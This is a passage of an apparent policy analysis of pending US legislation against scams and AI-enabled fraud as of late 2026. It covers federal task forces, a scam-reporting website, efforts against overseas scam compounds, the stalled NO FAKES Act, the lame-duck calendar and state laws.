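| Strategic Task Force on Scam Prevention Act (H.R. 5967) | FTC, working with the Justice Department | Joint work against digital scams, with advice from industry | Subcommittee approval, September 1, 2026 |
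| TRAPS Act (H.R. 4936 and S. 2019) | Treasury | Report within a year, then annual updates for three years | House committee approval, 49–0, September 16, 2026 |
| National Office for Scam and Fraud Prevention Act | New White House office | National strategy, common terms, spending review, annual report | Introduction, November 18, 2026 |

None of the five puts the FBI in charge, as the GAO recommended.

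In June NBC News reported on a bill to centralize the government's work against online fraud. The bill was almost certainly the ReportScams.gov Act, because the Senate Aging Committee's *Sens. Rick Scott, Maggie Hassan Introduce Legislation to Streamline Scam Reporting* includes a news headline with nearly the same wording. Hassan and Scott, a Florida Republican, introduced the act on June 15, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, according to U.S. Congress' *ReportScams.gov Act* (2026).

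A victim would fill in one form on the new website, and the government would send it, with the victim's contact details, to the right federal agencies and state police. The site would also explain how to recognize scams and what to do after one. A steering committee of agencies would write an action plan and work toward a four-year target for reducing the number and cost of scams. Sen. Maggie Hassan's *Senators Hassan, Scott Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Establish ReportScams.Gov* quotes Erin West, a former prosecutor who founded the anti-scam group Operation Shamrock, praising the proposed quarterly progress reports.

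The target is the bill's boldest feature, but the website could make it seem to have been missed. If twice as many victims reported their losses because the form was easier, the reported total could double even if actual losses fell that year. The government would need to survey the public regularly to know whether losses were rising or more victims were reporting them.

Britt's bill would create an office in the Executive Office of the President to write a national strategy, help agencies and companies share information, and coordinate public education and help for victims, according to *Britt fights to protect hardworking Americans from scams* (Blevins, 2026). The office would also write what a Britt aide calls a "lexicon of fraud", so that agencies use the same names for the same crimes and can combine their figures.

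In December 2025, two House members, one from each party, proposed a White House office to oversee a national strategy against scams, according to Rep. George Whitesides' *This bill would create a first of its kind agency* (2025).

A White House office can call cabinet departments to a meeting more easily than the FTC can, but its influence would depend heavily on the president's interest. The office Britt proposes would review federal spending on fraud prevention but not control it. The White House drug policy office, by comparison, can formally declare an agency's drug-control budget inadequate.

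Six financial industry groups, including the American Bankers Association, support Britt's bill. They correctly say that scammers exploit gaps between banks, telephone companies and online platforms. As with the SCAM Act, they also have an interest in drawing attention away from refunds. But Britt's bill would impose no specific duties on telephone companies or platforms, so it threatens those companies much less than the SCAM Act does.

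The narrower *Taskforce for Recognizing and Averting Payment Scams Act* (TRAPS Act) would have the Treasury chair a panel of agencies, banks, technology companies and groups that support victims. The panel would study payment scams, assess ways of preventing them and recommend changes, including ways to make federal, state and tribal data more consistent. The bill's Senate sponsors include Mike Crapo, an Idaho Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat.

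Menendez and Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, would have the FTC lead a task force with 11 other agencies and departments, from the FBI to the Postal Service. The task force would consult executives from industries such as cryptocurrency, dating apps and generative AI. Houchin said that "no agency has been told to own it" and that warnings from one agency never reach another, which closely matches the GAO's findings.

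Yvette Clarke, a senior New York Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, questioned whether the FTC can still do the job. President Trump fired its two Democratic commissioners, and the Supreme Court upheld the dismissals. "Consumer protection does not exist without the agencies equipped and ready to enforce," she said. Her objection is partly about the administration's priorities, which would also affect a different lead agency. After the Court's decision, an FTC task force would depend on the president's support almost as much as a White House office would.

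### Whether a task force can do more than advise

The most common criticism of these bills is that they would add meetings and reports to a government that already has many. *Congress Wants a New Payment-Scam Task Force* (2026), a post on Bureaucracy Times, a blog about federal agencies, notes that the TRAPS Act would mainly produce advice. Agencies would not have to adopt a common complaint form, carry out any recommendation or reduce losses. According to the post, CBO estimates the cost at roughly $1 million over five years.

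The same post raises a question about secrecy. The TRAPS Act would exempt the panel from chapter 4 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, which concerns inspectors general. The law on open meetings of advisory committees is in chapter 10, so the reference may be a drafting error. Companies on the panel would help write recommendations about their own industries, so the public would have a reason to see how they did it. The House committee left the wording in place when it amended the bill.

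CSIS makes a different criticism, that task forces without their own funding tend to become less active. Its example is the Forced Labor Enforcement Task Force, which lists companies that use forced labor and relies on staff borrowed from its member agencies. It added 144 companies in its first three years and none after January 15, 2025. CSIS thinks the lack of funding may explain this, but a shift in political priorities fits at least as well, because the task force had no funding of its own in its productive years either and the additions stopped five days before a change of administration. Funding alone would not protect a scam task force from such a shift.

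Supporters can reply that Congress needs advice. Members are choosing between bills on platforms, banks and telephone companies, but have poor data on which bills would prevent the most losses. A panel on which banks and technology companies had to compare their records could help them choose. CSIS accepts that the TRAPS Act could be a first step, since no unified federal strategy exists. The Act's cost is also trivial compared with the losses.

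This reply becomes weaker as the number of task forces grows. If Congress passed several of these bills, the State Department, the FTC, the Treasury and a White House office would each lead part of the work, and someone would have to coordinate them. The administration's executive orders of March 2026 already direct agencies to work together on cybercrime and fraud. Of the five bills, the ReportScams.gov Act is least open to the criticism, because victims could use its website even if nobody read the action plan.

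### Scam compounds beyond the reach of local police

American police with new software may trace a victim's cryptocurrency to a wallet in Cambodia but be unable to go further. *Fighting Back* cites estimates of up to 150 scam centers in Southeast Asia with as many as 300,000 trafficked workers. Grants to American police will not close these centers, and CSIS points out that the TRAPS Act's panel would not be structured to address the international side of the problem.

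Local police can still help with the parts of these scams that happen in the United States. Many scams need a domestic bank account, a person to collect cash or a SIM box in a rented room. Officers who reach victims early may persuade them to stop paying, and their tracing can give federal investigators evidence that links hundreds of small cases. AARP, which supports the GUARD Act, says victims often told its helpline that their local police lacked the tools to investigate. The bill addresses that complaint, though it would not shut down the overseas scam compounds.

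The Dismantle Foreign Scam Syndicates Act would have the secretary of state lead a strategy to shut down scam compounds and report each year on matters such as the money recovered and the number of people held there. The president could sanction people who run the compounds and officials who profit from them, and the State Department could support trafficking victims. A Senate bill, the Scam Compound Accountability and Mobilization Act, would do much the same but require less detailed reports.

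The House bill originally included $30 million for the strategy. In December 2025 a committee removed that sum and told the State Department to fund the strategy with money meant for fighting drug trafficking and other international crime. Efforts against scam compounds would then compete with efforts against drug cartels for the same funds.

Another bill, the STOP Scammers Act, would let the Treasury designate foreign groups that try to scam Americans and freeze their American assets. CSIS expects the freezes to have limited direct effect on foreign gangs, but thinks they could deter companies from doing business with the gangs. CSIS also wants strict standards of evidence, because gangs hide behind front companies and the government could designate an honest firm by mistake.

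The Justice Department already has a Scam Center Strike Force, which has operated for about a year with more than 150 staff, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The House Wants a Scam Task Force* (2026), which notes that the House bill never mentions it. In October 2025 the Treasury and Britain announced their largest joint action against criminal networks in Southeast Asia. A new task force under the State Department could add diplomatic pressure on governments that tolerate scam compounds, which prosecutors are poorly placed to do. To avoid duplication, the bill would need to specify how the task force and the strike force should divide the work.

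## The chances of passage at the end of 2026

By early December 2026, the House had passed at least four bills against scams, and the Senate had apparently passed none of them. The House passed the latest, the Dismantle Foreign Scam Syndicates Act, on November 18, almost a year after its committee markup (Select Committee on the CCP, *House Passes Select Committee-Supported Legislation Cracking Down on China-Linked Scam Centers*, 2026). The bill targets overseas scam compounds. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee that studies competition with China, led the bill with Jefferson Shreve and urged the Senate to advance it quickly. He says China-linked scam centers steal more than $10 billion a year from American families (Select Committee on the CCP, *ICYMI*, 2026).

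| Bill | Aim | Furthest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Exploitation Prevention Act (H.R. 2478) | Delays on suspicious mutual fund withdrawals | Passed the House, June 2026 |
| GUARD Act (H.R. 2978) | Police grants for fraud cases | Passed the House, September 15, 2026 |
| Dismantle Foreign Scam Syndicates Act (H.R. 5490) | Strategy and sanctions against scam compounds | Passed the House, November 18, 2026 |
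| AI PLAN Act (H.R. 2152) | Yearly report on AI and financial crime | Sent to the full House, June 24, 2026 |
| NO FAKES Act (S. 4591) | Right to control AI copies of one's voice and face | Senate committee approval, June 18, 2026 |
| TRAPS Act (H.R. 4936) | Treasury panel on payment scams | House committee approval, September 16, 2026 |
| AI Fraud Deterrence Act (H.R. 6306) | Higher fines for fraud with AI | In committee since November 2025 |
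| AI Scam Prevention Act (S. 3495) | Ban on impersonation and on helping impersonators | In committee since December 2025 |
| SCAM Act (S. 3774 and H.R. 7548) | Advertiser checks by platforms | In committee since February 2026 |
| AI Fraud Accountability Act (S. 3982 and H.R. 7786) | New crime of digital impersonation for fraud | In committee since March 2026 |

Official records show only that the last four bills were introduced and referred to committee. The most recent trackers to list no further action are from the summer. A committee vote since then is possible but unlikely, because the House took a six-week recess before the election and has had few working days since.

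None of the bills that passed the House would regulate platforms or AI companies. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by September 17. The House had passed the GUARD Act two days earlier. Sponsors may therefore do better in the House by presenting a fraud bill as help for the police than as AI regulation. But the bills that passed also demand very little of private companies, which may matter more than how sponsors present them.

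### The calendar up to January 3

Democrats won both chambers in November, but Republicans control Congress until the new one takes office on January 3, 2027 (Henderson, *Lame Duck Session*, 2026). The lame-duck session was scheduled to last only five weeks (News From The States, *GOP Congress faces funding deadline, farm bill, lengthy to-do list*, 2026). The House left for Thanksgiving on November 19. When it returned on November 30, Congress had less than three scheduled weeks left (Politico, quoted in Political Wire, *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business*, 2026).

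Larger matters take priority during that time. Congress has to agree on government funding by December 11 to avoid a shutdown. Its leaders also want to finish the annual defense bill, a farm bill, nominations, and legislation on construction permits, college athletics and stock trading by members of Congress. Politico's list of these priorities does not include anti-scam legislation.

Attendance has been poor too. Nine Republicans and three Democrats missed every House vote in the week before Thanksgiving, and Republican leaders canceled a procedural vote after 14 of their members failed to appear, according to *Republican Hopes Fade for Passing Major Lame-Duck Priorities* (Rosenberg, 2026). Absences most endanger bills that only one party supports. That same week, with 32 members missing, the House voted 401 to 0 to pass a bill on how Congress estimates savings from preventive health care.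 It also passed the bill on scam compounds. Most of the anti-scam bills have bipartisan support, so they could pass despite the absences if leaders gave them a few minutes of floor time.

The Senate's quickest route for bills that have passed the House is to approve the House text unchanged. If the Senate amended the GUARD Act or passed its own version, the House would have to vote again before January 3.

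The AI PLAN Act and the TRAPS Act still need votes in both chambers. The TRAPS Act was pending on November 30, according to Bureaucracy Times. The SCAM Act also needs votes in both chambers, as well as a markup unless leaders bypass the committees, so it has almost no chance of passing on its own before the deadline.

The president can sign a bill shortly after the Congress that passed it has ended. Joe Biden signed the Social Security Fairness Act on January 5, 2025, two days after the 118th Congress ended. But a bill passed late can fail if the president doesn't sign it. An unsigned bill normally becomes law after the president has had it for ten days, but if Congress has adjourned for the final time by then, the bill fails and Congress cannot override the president.

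### One objection to the NO FAKES Act

Unanimous consent, which any senator can block, is the most realistic route for a small standalone bill. Party leaders usually ask every senator's office in advance whether anyone objects, and if nobody objects, the bill can pass within moments.

On September 30, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, tried to pass the NO FAKES Act this way. The bill would give people a federal right in their voice and appearance and let them sue over AI copies. Platforms would have to remove deepfakes that the person had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Blackburn has presented the bill partly as protection against scammers who use people's voices without permission, as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026). In the Ohio case,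 the son whose voice the caller cloned could apparently sue under the bill, but he would still have to find the caller.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected on the Senate floor. He argued that the bill was not ready because it might restrict free speech, including satire from sites such as *The Onion* and AI-generated images like those President Trump shares, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which draws on Politico's reporting. Cruz offered to work with Blackburn but said, "at least as of now, I object."

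Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat who sponsors the bill with Blackburn, replied that it was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is." It had been through hearings and a markup, and Cruz had voted for it in committee. That vote was not necessarily inconsistent with his position, because senators sometimes vote for an unfinished bill in committee to keep negotiations going. Several senators had raised First Amendment concerns at the markup but let the bill through because they expected to resolve them before a floor vote, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*.

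The two Republicans had also quarreled in 2025, when a deal to stop states from regulating AI for five years collapsed during negotiations on that year's tax and spending law. In the summer of 2026, negotiators discussed putting the NO FAKES Act into a package with limits on state AI laws and rules on children's online safety. Raw Story reports that Cruz told Trump the package had no realistic path through the Senate. It is hard to know how much this dispute influenced Cruz's objection.

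Blackburn's supporters could still ask for a regular vote, but an opponent can force the 60-vote test for ending debate twice, first on whether to take up the bill and then on the bill itself. Each round normally means waiting about two days, then up to 30 more hours of debate. With less than three weeks left, Senate leaders are unlikely to use one of those weeks on a single deepfake or fraud bill.

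Cruz is less of an obstacle to the GUARD Act, because he and Coons both sponsor the Senate version. A senator who dislikes the bill's cost could still block it. Cruz could more easily stop the SCAM Act, the AI Scam Prevention Act and the AI Fraud Accountability Act, because all three Senate bills are in his committee. He could leave them off its agenda without objecting in public, either because he opposes them or because he has other priorities.

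### Passage inside a larger bill

Supporters of a blocked bill can try to attach it to legislation that Congress has to pass. A senator who would object to the small bill alone may be unwilling to hold up the whole defense budget over it. The defense bill for 2026 included survivor benefits for the families of firefighters who die of job-related cancers, which had been a separate bill with 175 House cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025). Like police grants, these benefits have little to do with defense. Zach Nunn, who introduced the GUARD Act in the House, supported that measure.

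The defense bill for 2027 had passed the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Neither version is known to contain any of the main anti-scam bills, but negotiators from the two chambers could still add them while settling the final text, as they often do with other measures. The bill on foreign scam compounds would fit most naturally, since it deals with foreign governments and criminal groups with links to China.

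Anti-fraud bills could also pass as part of a funding deal. This would suit the GUARD Act, which needs money from Congress to have much effect. But if leaders agree only to extend current funding for a few weeks or months, they may keep other measures out so that the extension can pass quickly. Sponsors of unfinished bills also compete for the limited space in any large bill.

*Lame Duck, High Stakes* (2026), published in October by the law firm WilmerHale, predicted that losing either chamber would give Republicans more reason to act before January. So far, that pressure has produced few laws. Rosenberg found in mid-November that the Senate was confirming judges but most of the Republicans' other plans had stalled. The anti-scam bills have broader support than those plans, and the GUARD Act probably has the best chance of passing. Still, by the end of November it had been waiting in the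 Senate for more than two months, and it may well expire.

### What Democratic control would change

The main change in January will be who runs the committees. Maria Cantwell of Washington is the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and would normally succeed Cruz. All three fraud bills in that committee have a Democratic sponsor, which should improve their chances of getting a hearing. But Cantwell also has other plans for AI. In October she published a framework on "catastrophic" AI risks, Law360 reported. Work on scam advertisements would have to compete with that for the committee's time.

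*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Ted Lieu, who introduced the AI Fraud Deterrence Act in the House, has privately asked Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI. Such a committee could give AI scams more attention, but it would not necessarily speed up Lieu's bill, because select committees usually investigate and recommend, while the regular committees send bills to the floor. Democrats may also rewrite the proposal for an FTC-led scam task force, since Yvette Clarke has questioned whether the weakened agency can do the job.

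The change could matter most for refunds. The Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee rejected making banks refund authorized payments. Maxine Waters, the committee's top Democrat, would normally become its chair, and Elizabeth Warren would be in line to lead the Senate Banking Committee. In 2024, they and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to extend the Electronic Fund Transfer Act's protection to customers whom scammers trick into sending money. If they revive it, Congress would debate something close to the British rule, and banks would fight it much harder than they have fought any bill in the table.

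Democrats will still need Republican help to reach 60 votes in the Senate, and they will need either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Solender reports that in September Trump dismissed warnings about AI taking over the world as a "hoax" and attacked calls for strong regulation. Those remarks concerned much larger risks than fraud, and the White House has asked for tougher law enforcement against AI scams on older people. Trump also signed Cruz's 2025 law against intimate deepfakes, which requires platforms to remove them. He may therefore accept narrow new duties for platforms when the victims are sympathetic. The police and task force bills look more likely to get his signature than the SCAM Act, and liability for AI companies looks least likely.

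If Katie Britt's bill for a White House fraud office doesn't pass in the lame-duck session, "it will continue to be a priority" in the next Congress, an aide told Schoeff. Britt will then be in the minority and will need a Democratic chair to take up the bill. An earlier version of Lieu and Neal Dunn's bill expired in January 2025, and they introduced the current one almost 11 months later. Sponsors can avoid such a delay by filing the same text on the first day of the new Congress, but the House's 414 votes for delays on mutual fund withdrawals will no longer count.

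### State laws and preemption

States have acted without waiting for Congress. Utah passed a law in 2026 on cryptocurrency kiosks, machines that turn cash into cryptocurrency, according to KSL's *Here's what Utah, federal lawmakers are doing to crack down*. The law requires scam warnings and limits certain transactions. If a scammer told a retiree to put $15,000 into a kiosk with a limit of, for example, $2,000 a day, the payment would take eight days, and a relative or bank teller might find out before all the money was sent. But the law covers only one of several ways to pay, so the scammer could ask for a wire transfer instead.

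In September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed legislation with tougher penalties for telephone and text scams, including those that use AI, fake warrants or impersonation, according to *Florida AG proposes tougher penalties to target scam calls and texts* (Cowan, 2026). The state legislature would still have to pass it. Longer sentences in Florida would have the same weakness as longer federal ones, because many of the callers are abroad. Utah avoids that problem by regulating machines inside the state, whose operators have to obey the law or stop doing business there.

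State action leaves gaps that Congress is better placed to close. A Utah detective may need records from a bank in Delaware and help from police in Nevada. Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, told reporters in August that Congress should make it easier for police to share information across state lines. Section 230 also limits what states can require of platforms.

None of the main fraud bills appears to broadly preempt, or override, state law. The SCAM Act would leave state laws in place. A new federal crime does not normally stop a state from prosecuting the same fraud under its own law, and grants to police or reports to Congress would not conflict with state law.

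The greater threat to state laws comes from general AI legislation. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from the tax and spending bill, but the idea returned in the package that negotiators discussed in 2026. The effect of such a ban on scam laws would depend on its wording. Utah's kiosk law applies whether or not the scammer used AI, so a ban on state AI rules should not affect it. A state law that required voice-cloning companies to check for consent would be at much greater risk. If Congress overrode such laws without replacing them with a federal duty, people would have less protection from AI scams than before.
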